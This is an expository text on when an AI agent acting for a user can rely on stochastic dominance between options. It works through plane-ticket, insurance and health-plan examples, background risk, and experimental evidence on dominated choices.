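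Certainty itself may also affect people's choices. Andreoni and Sprenger (2010) found that expected utility described choices well when outcomes were far from certain, but failed near certainty for about 40% of subjects. The simplest model that fitted was a direct preference for certainty. This preference does no harm when the dominating action is a sure payment, but it can make the rule choose against the user's wishes when the sure payment is dominated. For example, the rule would choose a gamble that pays $10 or $100 over a sure $10, though a user with this preference might rather have the sure $10.

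### How often people choose dominated gambles

In *Testing for risk aversion* (2001), the economists Moshe and Haim Levy concluded that most people are not risk-averse. They asked 132 students and 62 practitioners to imagine investing $10,000 in one of two stocks. The first would lose $500 or gain $500, $1,000 or $2,000, with probability 1/4 each. The second would gain nothing or $1,500, with probability 1/2 each. Both gain $750 on average. The second dominates the first, but not obviously, because their averages are equal when gains are capped at $500 or at $1,000. The same data appear in two later papers, as Wakker points out in *Note to Compare Four Papers by Haim Levy and Moshe Levy* (2003), so the three reports are not independent evidence.

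Bruner (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance*, objected that Levy and Levy had used hypothetical stakes and had not measured subjects' attitudes to risk separately, and that some subjects may have made mistakes. Bruner paid each of 106 students for one of their 30 decisions, chosen at random. In 20 of the decisions, students chose between a sure $5 and a lottery whose average payoff rose step by step, which showed how risk-averse they were. In the other ten, they chose between two lotteries with the same average payoff, such as a 20% chance of $10 and a 50% chance of $4. The lottery with the smaller prize and the better odds dominates, except in the fifth pair, where the two lotteries were identical.

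Among the students who were risk-averse in both sets of choices with the sure $5, 76% picked the dominating lottery at least seven times out of ten, as did 96% of the very risk-averse. Someone choosing at random would do this 17% of the time. Only a third of the risk-averse students and half of the very risk-averse ones picked it every time. Bruner attributes most choices of the other lottery to error, because they became rarer as risk aversion rose. If that is right, an agent that follows the dominance rule serves these users better than their own unaided choices would.

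Every payoff in Bruner's lotteries was zero or a gain, but people choose differently when they can lose money. Brooks and colleagues gave 90 students 95 choices between a prospect and a riskier version with the same average, with one choice played for real. The students chose the safer, dominating option 61% of the time when all outcomes were gains, 50% when there were both gains and losses, and 41% when all were losses. For example, 56 of the 90 preferred a sure £3 to a 1/5 chance of £15, but only 29 preferred a sure loss of £3 to a 1/5 chance of losing £15. Random mistakes would pull these numbers towards 45, half the students, so they can't explain the choices over losses. The losses came out of a £17 payment for taking part, and people may gamble more freely with money they have just received. Even so, an agent should not assume that a user who is cautious about gains is also cautious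 about losses.

Economists have disagreed about what such choices reveal. Levy and Levy (2002), in *Prospect Theory*, tested that theory with gambles that mixed gains and losses, and concluded that people's utility is convex for gains and concave for losses, the reverse of what the theory assumes. Wakker replied that they had left out probability weighting. When four outcomes are equally likely, Tversky and Kahneman's formulas give the best and the worst a weight of 0.29 each and the middle two only 0.13 and 0.16. With these weights, prospect theory predicts what the majority chose in all three disputed comparisons. Levy and Levy (2003), in *Risk-Aversion, Risk-Seeking, and Subjective Probability Weighting*, accepted the calculation but denied that people distort probabilities when outcomes are equally likely. Bernheim and Sprenger (2019) later gave some support to doubts about such weighting.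 When they changed a payoff's rank, its relative weight moved by no more than about 3% in either direction.

The dispute matters less for the default rule than for prospect theory, because both sides describe people whose utility is convex somewhere, over losses in one account and over gains in the other. The dispute also leaves the 2001 result unexplained. Wakker's formulas value the dominating stock at 262 and the dominated one at 169, so a typical prospect-theory investor would have chosen the dominating stock. Investors who chose the other stock were either risk-seeking over gains or, as Bruner suspected, making mistakes about an imaginary investment.

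### When the user disputes the odds

A user may disagree with the agent's probabilities even if the agent's estimates have no sampling error. The $390 refundable ticket dominates the cheap one if the meeting has a 1/4 chance of moving. But if the traveller puts that chance at 1/10, the cheap ticket leaves $660 on average and the refundable one leaves $610, so a traveller who is only slightly risk-averse prefers the cheap ticket. The refundable ticket dominates only for travellers who put the chance at 22.5% or more.

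No action can suit every risk-averse user whatever their beliefs unless it is at least as good as the alternatives in every state, where a state is a way the uncertain facts could turn out, such as the meeting moving. Otherwise a user who is certain of the wrong state will reject it. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Playing It Safe*, therefore ask for something weaker. They call action a *safer* than action b if making the user more risk-averse can only enlarge the set of beliefs at which the user prefers a. They proved that this holds exactly when, for every state s in which a pays more and every state r in which b pays more,

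b(r) ≥ a(s) and a(r) ≥ b(s).

In other words, when a is the better choice, it never pays more than b does when b is better, and when a is the worse choice, it never pays less than b does when b is worse. The refundable ticket meets this condition because it leaves $610 in both states, which is between the $300 and $700 that the cheap ticket can leave. Likewise, a loan to a firm is safer than a share of its cash flow, whatever the investor thinks of the firm's prospects, as long as neither pays more in every state.

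If a is safer than b and has at least as high a mean under the user's beliefs, then a second-order dominates b under those beliefs. So the agent and the traveller need to agree only that the chance is at least 22.5%, not that it is 25%. If the traveller can give only a range of probabilities, the agent compares the actions' means at both ends of the range. The guarantee also holds for users who don't maximise expected utility, provided they respect second-order dominance. It doesn't hold for a user who judges each action by the least favourable probabilities in a range, because widening the range can count against the safer action.

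Being safer is a stricter condition than dominance between two known distributions. In the previous section's worked menu, A pays 60 or 100 at even odds and dominates C, which pays 50, 70 or 90 with equal chance. If the draws are independent, A pays 100 and C pays 50 in one possible state (state 1), and A pays 60 and C pays 90 in another (state 2). For A to be safer, C would have to pay at least 100 in state 2, but it pays only 90. A user who assigns probability 3/8 to state 1 and 5/8 to state 2 expects 75 from either action. If this user has no use for more than 90, A is worth 71.25 and C is worth 75. The safer-than relation is also not always transitive, so an agent with a longer menu has to compare its candidate with each alternative directly.

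An agent can learn something from a past choice by a user whose beliefs and utility function it doesn't know. Suppose the traveller once bought the $300 ticket when the refundable one cost $420. The $300 ticket has now sold out, and two other airlines offer tickets with a change fee. The agent puts the chance of a move at 40% and doesn't know that the traveller puts it at 29%.

| Ticket | Left if the meeting stays | Left if it moves | Average at 40% | Average at 29% |
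|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300, no refund | $700 | $300 | $540 | $584 |
| $420, free changes | $580 | $580 | $580 | $580 |
| $360, $200 change fee | $640 | $440 | $560 | $582 |
| $400, $120 change fee | $600 | $480 | $552 | $565 |

The $400 ticket second-order dominates the $300 one by the agent's odds, but the traveller may not share those odds. A risk-neutral traveller who puts the chance at 29% can prefer the $300 ticket to the $420 one and still prefer the $420 ticket to the $400 one, because the $420 ticket leaves $580 on average and the $400 one leaves $565.

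*How to Make an Action Better* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2024) gives the condition under which the inference is valid. The new action must pay more than b in every state where a does, and in every state it must pay at least λa + (1 − λ)b, for a single λ between 0 and 1. The $360 ticket meets this condition with λ = 1/2. Since the traveller preferred the $300 ticket to the $420 one, a coin toss between them is at least as good as the $420 ticket. In each state, the $360 ticket pays the average of the two without the toss's risk, so a risk-averse traveller likes it at least as much as the toss. This argument doesn't use the probability that the meeting moves. The $400 ticket fails the condition because λ would have to be at most 1/6 if the meeting stays and at least 5/14 if it moves.

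Without risk aversion, the new action must beat b wherever a does, and it must also pay at least as much as a in every state or at least as much as b in every state. The $360 ticket does neither. For example, it leaves $640, which doesn't help a traveller who bought the cheap ticket because they needed $700 that evening.

### Signs that an assumption has failed

Phrases in the request such as "at least", "by six" or "otherwise there's no point" suggest that the user has a threshold, and the agent should then compare each option's chance of meeting it. A user who talks about winning back a loss or breaking even may be risk-seeking until they have done so.

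The agent can also work out how far each assumption has to shift before dominance fails. For the $390 ticket, it fails if the chance of the meeting moving is below 22.5%, or if the flight takes four hours longer and the traveller values an hour of their time at more than $2.50. Nearly every traveller does, so the agent shouldn't rely on dominance for the longer flight. The probability limit is close enough to the agent's estimate of 25% to justify asking the traveller one question: "Is there at least a one-in-four chance that your meeting will move?"

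A user's refusal of a dominating action is also evidence, but a single refusal is weak evidence. Bruner's risk-averse students picked the dominating lottery 7.8 times out of ten on average. If users independently made mistakes at the implied rate of 22%, they would refuse three times in a row only about 1% of the time, so after three refusals the agent should suspect that one of its assumptions is wrong. If the user accepts dominating actions that offer gains but refuses those that involve a sure cost, the likely cause is the attitude to losses that Brooks and colleagues observed.

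A user's attitude to risk can't explain why they refuse an offer that *first-order* dominates, because no such attitude justifies the refusal under expected utility. Bruner included choices of this kind as a check, and 97% of subjects took the better option. A traveller who chooses the $300 ticket over the apparently identical $280 one probably distrusts the website, knows of a difference between the tickets that the agent has missed, or faces another risk that the choice offsets. The agent should ask the traveller which of these is the reason and not change its estimate of their risk tolerance.

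## Whether to compare the action alone or the user's whole position

Suppose a user has 1,000 and a 10% chance of losing 500 of it, and full insurance costs 50. If the agent considers only the gains and losses from the policy, buying it gains 450 with probability 1/10 and loses 50 with probability 9/10. That averages zero, so not buying, which yields zero for certain, second-order dominates buying. If the agent instead considers the user's total wealth, buying dominates, because it leaves the user with 950 for certain, while not buying leaves 1,000 with probability 9/10 and 500 with probability 1/10, which also averages 950.

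Both calculations apply the rule correctly, but the first uses a narrow frame (the action's own payoff) and the second uses a wide frame (the user's whole position). The wide frame is right in principle, because people's welfare depends on what they end up with overall. However, an agent usually sees only a small part of the user's position.

If the rest of the user's position is certain, the two comparisons agree, because adding a fixed sum to every payoff shifts all the distributions equally. They can disagree only when the rest is uncertain, and then the result depends heavily on whether that uncertainty is related to the action. Here it is related, because the policy pays out exactly when the user suffers the loss.

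Even in the wide frame, insurance rarely dominates, because most insurers charge more than they expect to pay out. At a premium of 60, the insured user has 940 and the uninsured user has 950 on average, so neither choice dominates. Insurance would dominate if the chance of the loss were at least 12%. If the insurer rejects one valid claim in ten and charges a fair premium of 45, the insured user has a 1% chance of ending up with 455, which is worse than the uninsured user's worst case of 500, so insurance again fails to dominate. The wide frame is still useful in these cases, because in the narrow frame the agent would conclude that every risk-averse user should go without cover.

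### Background risk that is independent of the action

Many of a user's other risks, such as the value of their house, are independent of the action and can't undo dominance. For any fixed outcome z of the other risk, u(x + z) is still an increasing concave function of x, so the dominating action has at least as high an expected utility at every z, and therefore on average over z. The $390 refundable ticket dominates the $300 one whether the traveller has a volatile share portfolio or a fixed income, so the agent doesn't have to ask which.

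Independent risk can also *create* dominance. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, proved that if X has a higher mean than Y, there is some independent noise Z such that X + Z first-order dominates Y + Z. Adding further independent noise preserves the result. To see why, compare the chances of ending up at or below a level s:

P(Y + Z ≤ s) − P(X + Z ≤ s) = ∫ [F_Y(t) − F_X(t)] f_Z(s − t) dt,

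where f_Z is the density of the noise. The bracket on its own integrates to E[X] − E[Y], which is positive. If f_Z is nearly flat across the range of payoffs, the whole integral is positive too, and X is less likely than Y to leave the user at or below s. The difficulty is to make this work at every s, including levels far out in the tails, since no density is flat everywhere. Pomatto and colleagues' noise is nearly always normal but occasionally includes extra shocks, which thicken its tails.

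Their second theorem is that if X and Y have the same mean and X has the lower variance, some independent noise Z makes X + Z second-order dominate Y + Z. For example, let X pay 0 with probability 1/10 and 10 otherwise, and let Y pay 5 or 13 with equal probability. Both have mean 9, and X has the lower variance (9 against 16). X doesn't dominate Y because its worst payoff is lower, but adding enough of the right noise to both makes X + Z dominate Y + Z.

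With a single source of noise added, second-order dominance can also rank every action in a finite menu by its mean, if the means all differ. For a user with that much background risk, the action with the highest mean dominates all the others, so the default rule becomes risk-neutral. It would choose the $300 ticket over the $420 one without needing a fallback.

### How much background risk is enough

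The noise need not be large. For a gamble that wins $12 or loses $10 at even odds, Pomatto and colleagues found suitable noise with a standard deviation of $3,525. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) gives a general condition that compares the riskiness of the gamble with the size of the background risk.

The measure of riskiness, due to Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano, uses a particular family of utility functions. CARA utility (constant absolute risk aversion) is u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw), where a larger α means more risk aversion. A user with this utility makes the same choice about a gamble at every level of wealth. For a gamble X that has a positive mean but can lose money, the riskiness R(X) is the number that solves

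E[exp(−X/R)] = 1.

A CARA user with α = 1/R is indifferent to the gamble, and more cautious CARA users refuse it. For an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, R is about $110. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten also multiplies R by ten.

The size of the background risk W depends on how steeply its density g can rise:

S(W) = 1 / (the largest value of g′(a)/g(a)).

The density can grow by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, over a distance of S dollars. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially, S is the standard deviation divided by √2. Accepting X first-order dominates refusing it if X has a positive mean and R(X) ≤ S(W) (Mu and colleagues, Theorem 1).

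The proof treats G, the cumulative distribution function of the background risk, as a utility function. The user ends up at or below a with probability E[G(a − X)] after accepting the gamble and G(a) after refusing it. Acceptance therefore dominates if a person with utility G would turn down the reverse gamble, −X, at every level of wealth. Since the density g never grows at a proportional rate above 1/S, that person is nowhere more risk-loving than someone with utility exp(a/S). Someone with utility exp(a/S) turns down −X exactly when E[exp(−X/S)] ≤ 1, which is the condition R(X) ≤ S. When that condition holds, the person with utility G turns down −X too.

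Mu and colleagues calculate how large the standard deviation of the background risk must be before everyone who prefers more to less has to accept an even-odds gamble:

| Gain / loss | Laplace | Logistic | Normal, limited liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 / $10 | $156 | $200 | $3,319 |
| $110 / $100 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
| $1,100 / $1,000 | $15,569 | $19,967 | $33,361 |

In the normal column, average wealth is $100,000 and liability is limited, so wealth below zero counts as zero. By comparison, $100,000 in an S&P 500 index fund has a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year.

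The theorem also applies to the plane tickets. Choosing the $300 ticket over the $420 refundable one gains the traveller $120 with probability 3/4 and loses $280 with probability 1/4. The riskiness of that gamble is about $809. The $300 ticket first-order dominates the refundable one if the traveller's other wealth has a standard deviation of at least about $1,140 under a Laplace distribution, or about $1,470 under a logistic one. The consultant in the first section probably has that much uncertainty in a pension fund alone.

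For risk-averse users, Mu and colleagues prove a second-order version. It replaces S with

S₂(W) = 1 / (the largest value of g(a)/G(a)),

which is never smaller than S, so it never requires more background risk. It helps if the density has a steep hump in the middle but a thick lower tail. For the Laplace and logistic distributions, however, S₂ equals S, and knowing that the user is risk-averse doesn't lower the thresholds at all.

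These results cover a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. If both actions are risky, a higher mean is enough for dominance only when the background risk has thick tails on both sides.

### Why the tails matter

The $11/$10 gamble can move the user across a very low level of wealth, a, in either direction. It lifts them above a if their other wealth is less than $11 below a and they win, and it drops them below a if their other wealth is less than $10 above a and they lose. If the density of their other wealth rises steeply around a, that wealth is much more likely to be just above a than just below it, so the gamble makes ending up below a more likely. The lower tail of a normal distribution gets proportionally steeper without limit, so this always happens at some level. The tails of the Laplace and logistic distributions never exceed a fixed proportional steepness, so it need not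 happen with them.

With a standard deviation of $3,319, the normal density becomes too steep for the theorem only at about $100,000, or thirty standard deviations, below the mean. The result holds under limited liability because the wealth levels where the density is too steep are all below zero. No agent could learn from data how a user's wealth is distributed that far from the mean. The problem with rare failures described in the previous sections is worse here, because the agent needs to know the tail of the distribution of the user's total wealth, not just the tail for a single product.

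CARA users show what the tails do to the guarantee. With independent background risk,

E[exp(−α(W + X))] = E[exp(−αW)] × E[exp(−αX)],

so the background risk scales the accept and refuse options equally and can't change the choice. A CARA user with α above 1/R(X) refuses the gamble alone and still refuses it on top of any normal risk. If W has a Laplace distribution with S at least as large as R, the first factor is infinite for this user. Accepting and refusing both have an expected utility of minus infinity, and expected-utility theory can't rank them. The thick tail has therefore removed the most cautious users from the comparison without giving them a reason to accept. A developer who claims that "every risk-averse user would agree" on this basis is claiming less than it sounds.

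People with large background risks still often refuse small gambles. Mu and colleagues cite a survey by Nicholas Barberis, Ming Huang and Richard Thaler in which 71% of bank clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, refused a hypothetical even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. Loss aversion alone doesn't explain this. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a prospect-theory user who took background risk into account would accept the $11/$10 gamble once the standard deviation of the background risk reached $44 to $62, depending on the shape of its distribution. Mu and colleagues conclude that people who refuse such gambles are probably judging them in isolation.

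An agent could treat that as a mistake and correct it, but the wide frame can also misdescribe the user's situation. The traveller whose $1,000 must also cover a hotel can't pay for the room with a pension fund. If the user can't draw on wealth when a loss must be paid, changes in the value of that wealth don't make the loss easier to bear.

### Tarsney's argument about total value

Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2020) applies the same effect to ethics. Always maximising expected value would require us to give up a large, certain good for a minuscule chance of an astronomically larger one. Tarsney proposes instead that a choice is permissible as long as no alternative first-order dominates it. On its own, this rule seems far too lax, because it doesn't even require us to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving 10.

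Tarsney replies that anyone who cares about the total amount of value in the world is deeply uncertain about that total, whatever they do. An option that saves two lives or causes one death at even odds dominates doing nothing if the density of background value never falls by more than half within any stretch of three lives. This condition is easy to satisfy when the background distribution is wide and has thick tails. Suppose the background value has a Laplace distribution and is 95% likely to lie within 500 lives of its mean. If the chance of the death stays at 50% and the chance of saving two lives is p, acting has the higher expected value once p exceeds 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing once p exceeds about 0.25226.

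For a long shot that could save 2,000 lives, however, acting has the higher expected value once p exceeds 0.00025, but dominance requires it only above about 0.0030, a probability twelve times as high. When the alternative is to save some lives for certain, a long shot whose probability is too low can't dominate, however large its payoff. The cutoff is roughly the number of lives saved for certain divided by the interquartile range of the background value (the width of its middle half). With 10 certain lives and a range of a billion, it is around one in 100 million, and below that a person may choose either option.

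Tarsney gives several reasons for assuming thick tails. One is that there is no known upper limit on the size of the universe, or on the number of beings in it whose welfare counts. Another is that if someone gives any credence to a thick-tailed distribution, their overall distribution has thick tails too. If the universe is infinite, the argument depends on how infinite worlds should be compared, which Tarsney leaves open.

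One objection is that the rule is still too demanding. If the range of possible values for the universe is wide enough, the rule would require giving up 100 certain lives for a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of human extinction. Tarsney accepts this and considers it a better argument for the long shot than any before it. But the dominance must also hold in the far tails of the universe's value, so someone who doubts that they know those tails can reasonably give the conclusion less weight.

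### Sequences of choices

An agent that books trips, renews policies and moves savings for the same user makes many choices, and their combined outcome is what affects the user. If the risks are independent and the agent takes a dominating action each time, the total dominates the total from any other combination of actions. We can show this by swapping in the dominating actions one at a time and treating the remaining choices as background risk.

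This fails when the risks are related. Suppose a street trader's agent books a morning pitch and an afternoon pitch, and it will rain all day or not at all, with even odds. For each session, an outdoor pitch earns 110 if it is dry and 90 if it rains, and an indoor one earns 80 if it is dry and 120 if it rains. Both average 100, but the outdoor pitch varies less, so it dominates in each session. An agent that compares each session alone therefore books two outdoor pitches, which earn 220 or 180 in total. One of each earns 190 or 210, which dominates that total, so any risk-averse trader would prefer it.

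An action that second-order dominates the others on its menu has the highest mean on that menu. Means add even when the risks are related, so an agent that chooses the dominating action from each menu gets the highest total mean of any combination. No other combination can first-order dominate its total, because that would require a higher mean.

The fallback has no such protection. *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) reports an experiment in which people made two decisions at once, with independent draws. The first was between a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25% chance of winning £10. The second was between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10. With real money, 28% took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together leave a person £7.60 down with probability 3/4 and £2.40 up otherwise. This pair is dominated, because the opposite pair has the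 same odds and is 10p better in both cases. With large hypothetical sums, about 60% chose the dominated pair. Most people avoided the mistake when they were shown the four combined outcomes instead. Nobody in the laboratory then chose the dominated pair, and only 6% did in the survey.

An agent following the default rule would avoid this trap, because the sure loss of £7.50 dominates the gamble with the same mean. But it could fall into a similar one if its fallback applied a concave utility function to each choice separately. If utility is the square root of the payoff, an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth a sure 25, so the agent takes a sure 26 instead. An even chance of 100 or 200 is worth about 145.7, so the agent takes that gamble over a sure 145. The user ends up with 126 or 226. If the agent had made the opposite choices, the user would have had 145 or 245, which is 19 more in either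 case.

Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that judging gambles separately can leave a person with a worse combination than another they could have chosen, whenever the discount they apply to a gamble for its risk changes as all its payoffs move up or down by the same amount. Such a person may give up more money to avoid a risk in one payoff range than they would have had to give up to avoid the same risk in another range, where they accept it. Reversing both choices would leave them with the same overall risk and more money. Under expected utility, only users with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) apply the same discount everywhere. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) also shows that CARA preferences are the only ones for which judging monetary risks separately or together always leads to the same choices.

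*Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) studies a person who sorts sources of income into groups, values each group as a sure amount, and adds up those amounts. If the sources are independent, this person avoids first-order dominated totals only by putting everything in one group or using the same CARA utility for every group. If the sources can depend on each other, the person must either judge them all together or be risk-neutral, in which case judging them separately gives the same result. Ke and Zhang also show that merging groups makes dominated totals easier to avoid. An agent with several decisions open at once should therefore compare combinations of choices, at least for decisions that depend on the same events.

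The problem also arises when different agents handle a user's travel, insurance and savings. In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) consider a firm whose employees make independent decisions. They show that the combined result is guaranteed not to be first-order dominated only if all employees value gambles by the same CARA certainty equivalent or the same fixed weighted average of several. Two agents with different built-in degrees of caution can leave their user with a dominated total, even if each is consistent.

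Long sequences of choices also make the option with the highest mean more attractive. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value consistently over a long series of moral decisions. In the plane-ticket example, a traveller who always buys the $300 ticket instead of the $420 one has about a 10% chance of being worse off after 100 independent trips, and about a 1% chance after 400. Zhao's exception is needed because this chance never reaches zero. The cheap tickets therefore never dominate on their own, and a CARA traveller with α above 1/809 would refuse them for a thousand trips just as for one.

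### What the agent has to know

To use the wide frame, the agent needs to know how the action's payoff varies with the rest of the user's position, as well as the size of that position. For insurance, this includes whether the user already has cover. If a credit card would reimburse the loss of 500 and the new insurer won't pay twice, the new policy turns a sure 1,000 into a sure 950. The agent wastes the premium if it wrongly assumes the user has no cover, and leaves them exposed to the loss if it wrongly assumes they do.

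An unnoticed link between an action's outcome and the user's other finances can also remove apparent dominance. Suppose the traveller's meeting moves only if another client signs a contract that earns the traveller $400. The $300 ticket then leaves the traveller with $700 in either case, while the $390 refundable ticket leaves $610 or $1,010. The refundable ticket still has the higher average, but it no longer dominates, and a cautious traveller could prefer the sure $700. The agent can ask, "If the meeting moves, does anything else change for you financially?"

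Ignoring an independent risk is a much less serious mistake than assuming one that doesn't exist. An agent that ignores independent risks may overlook some dominating actions and use its fallback more often than necessary, but any dominating action it finds still dominates when those risks are included. An agent that assumes thick-tailed background risk the user doesn't have treats the action with the highest mean as safe for everyone. It then buys the $300 ticket for the traveller with the hotel bill, who has a 1/4 chance of being left with $300 instead of $580. An agent that knows little about its user should therefore look for related risks, such as losses that a policy would cover, but shouldn't count on independent ones to make a gamble acceptable.

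## How often a dominating action exists

Dominating actions are common when one option is cheaper than the others, or when the agent can first take a reversible step that has no downside. They are rare when a better worst case comes with a lower average payoff, as it does in most markets. Employer health plans in the United States are an exception, since one plan dominates the other at about half of the firms that researchers examined.

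### A sure payoff against a risky one

Suppose one action pays a sure amount c and another pays a random amount X. Comparing averages and minimums, which can usually only rule dominance out, settles the matter for such a pair:

- The risky action dominates exactly when X is never less than c.
- The sure payment dominates exactly when c is at least the average of X.

If c lies between X's lowest payoff and its average, neither action dominates.

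For the plane tickets, the $300 non-refundable fare leaves the traveller $600 on average and $300 at worst. A refundable ticket therefore dominates it at any price up to $400, and the $300 fare dominates a refundable ticket that costs $700 or more. At prices in between, the choice depends on the traveller's risk tolerance. This undecided range is as wide as the difference between the gamble's average and worst payoffs, so a rare, large loss can make it very wide. For example, an action that gains 100 with probability 0.999 and otherwise loses 5,000 has an average payoff of 94.9. No sure amount between −5,000 and 94.9 dominates it or is dominated by it.

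Doing nothing often amounts to a sure payoff of zero. An action with a positive average payoff and any chance of a loss then neither dominates doing nothing nor is dominated by it. This holds even for a 99% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1. (Thick-tailed background risk could change the result, but the agent shouldn't assume that the user has it.) So when doing nothing is available and safe, the rule can recommend only an action that cannot lose or, if no alternative gains on average, doing nothing.

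But doing nothing is often risky, as it was for the uninsured user in the previous section. When it is, an action that costs money can still dominate.

### Random gambles as a benchmark

For a sense of scale, suppose we draw four payoffs at random between 0 and 100 and give two to gamble A and two to gamble B. Each gamble pays one of its two amounts at even odds. If we sort the payoffs from x₁ (lowest) to x₄ (highest), there are three equally likely ways to pair them:

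| Pairing | Result |
|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ against x₃, x₄ | x₃, x₄ first-order dominates |
| x₁, x₃ against x₂, x₄ | x₂, x₄ first-order dominates |
| x₁, x₄ against x₂, x₃ | x₂, x₃ second-order dominates if its average is at least as high; otherwise neither dominates |

First-order dominance therefore holds with probability 2/3. When x₂ and x₃ are together, their gamble has the better worst case, so only a lower average can stop it from dominating. The draws are symmetric around 50, which makes this a coin toss, and second-order dominance holds with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

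The 2/3 is the same for any continuous distribution of payoffs, but the 5/6 depends on the distribution's shape. If most payoffs are small and a few are very large, as in an exponential distribution, x₂ and x₃ have the higher average only a quarter of the time, which lowers the probability of second-order dominance to 3/4.

Real menus contain fewer dominating actions than the random draws, where the action with the higher average has the worse bad case in only one pair in six. In a market, most pairs involve this trade-off, because sellers charge extra for safety, investors want a higher return for taking risk, and clearly inferior offers tend to lose their customers. If every pair on a menu involves it, no action dominates another.

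Longer menus make a dominating action rarer, but how much rarer depends on the same trade-off. If we draw more gambles in the way described above, the chance that one dominates all the others is 80% with three gambles and 79% with four, and it levels off at about 78.5% (π/4), because a long list of independent draws usually includes one that is close to the best on both average and worst payoff. A dominating action has to rank first on both. If an action's rank by average payoff is unrelated to its rank by worst payoff, the same action ranks first on both with probability 1/k on a menu of k actions, so a menu of ten has at most a 10% chance of containing a dominating action.

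Gambles with many possible payoffs are also harder to rank. Suppose two gambles each have n equally likely payoffs, and we split the same total at random among the payoffs of each, so their averages are equal. With two payoffs, the gamble with the narrower spread always dominates. With three, one gamble dominates the other with probability 3/4. *Entangled states are typically incomparable* (Jain, Kwan and Michelen, 2024) proves that this probability approaches zero as n grows. The paper is about quantum physics, but the relation it studies, majorisation, is the same as second-order dominance for gambles of this kind.

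The probability of dominance falls as the number of payoffs, n, grows because a dominating gamble must have tail averages at least as high at every level. At any one level short of the overall average, each gamble is equally likely to be ahead. Results at widely separated levels are nearly independent, so being ahead at all of them is like tossing a long run of heads. Earlier simulations that Jain and colleagues cite suggest that the probability shrinks roughly in proportion to n^−0.41, so ten times as many payoffs would divide it by about 2.6.

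The payoffs of two tickets for the same trip are related because they depend on the same few events. An agent should therefore look for a reason one action would dominate, such as a refund clause or a lower price for the same thing, rather than expect dominance to appear by chance among a thousand simulated outcomes.

### Employer health plans

Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans*, studied firms that offered employees a choice between a high-deductible plan and a lower-deductible one. (The deductible is what a patient pays each year before the insurer starts to contribute.) At 62% of the firms, the high-deductible plan had the lower worst-case cost, although one would expect it to be cheaper for healthy people and more expensive in a year of serious illness.

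The manuscript of *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans* (Liu and Sydnor, 2020) uses data from the Kaiser Family Foundation's annual survey of employers for 2011–2016. An employee's worst-case cost is the premium plus the plan's limit on out-of-pocket spending, minus whatever the employer pays into a health account. On average, the high-deductible plan's limit was $684 higher, but its premium was $604 lower and the employer put $520 into the account, so its worst case was about $440 cheaper.

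To compare the plans in full, Liu and Sydnor used 331 firms from the 2015 survey. Most plans charge separately for services such as office visits, drugs and surgery. The researchers kept each plan's deductible and spending limit but replaced the other charges with a single percentage, chosen so that the plan still covered the same share of typical medical costs. They could then calculate an employee's total cost under each plan, including the premium, for any amount of medical bills.

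| High-deductible plan compared with the other plan | Share of firms | Average enrolment in high-deductible plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper at every level of medical bills | 37% | 47% |
| Cheaper with no bills and with the highest bills, but dearer somewhere in between | 25% | 32% |
| Cheaper with no bills, dearer with the highest | 32% | 25% |
| Other patterns | 6% | 41–56% |

At the 37% of firms in the first row, the agent doesn't need to know the employee's health or attitude to risk, because the high-deductible plan costs less whatever happens. At firms where that plan costs more only for mid-range medical bills, whether it second-order dominates depends on how likely each level of bills is. Liu and Sydnor used the spending distribution behind the federal government's plan ratings and found that the high-deductible plan second-order dominated at 53% of all firms according to the paper's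 text, or 55% according to its tables. Assuming risk aversion therefore adds 16 to 18 percentage points to the share of firms where first-order dominance already settles the choice.

The result is similar for healthier and sicker employees. When Liu and Sydnor split a national sample by predicted medical spending, the plan dominated at 49% of firms for the lower half and 55% for the upper half. An average employee would save $569 a year by choosing it, and $1,121 at the firms where it is cheaper at every level of medical spending.

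These estimates assume that both plans give access to equally good doctors and hospitals, which the survey doesn't record. They also assume that employees value the employer's contribution like a cut in the premium (or in their medical bills, for one type of account) and don't mind managing the account. The results depend heavily on the last two assumptions. If the account causes $78 worth of hassle a year, the plan dominates at 49% of firms, but if it causes $1,110 worth, it dominates at 9%. Among firms with one common type of account, the plan dominates at 27% of firms for employees who ignore the employer's contribution and at 70% for those who pay in as much of their own money as the tax rules allow. An agent that handles the paperwork could remove some of the hassle, so dominance may be more common for its users than for people who manage on their own.

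Liu and Sydnor's main explanation for such lopsided menus is that healthier employees tend to choose high deductibles, which makes those plans cheaper to run, and employers pass on the difference. At firms where the deductibles were about $1,000 apart, a typical employee would pay $407 more in medical bills under the high-deductible plan, but its total premium was $952 lower. Some employers also seem to favour these plans deliberately. If agents moved all employees to the high-deductible plan, employers would probably adjust their contributions and the advantage would shrink. An agent should therefore repeat the comparison every year rather than assume that the high-deductible plan is still better.

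At firms where one health plan cost more than the other at every level of medical bills, most employees still chose the more expensive one. *Choose to Lose* (Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor, 2017) studied private-sector employees choosing from a standardised menu that included dominated plans. Employees routinely enrolled in the dominated plans, and those who earned less or were less healthy were more likely to.

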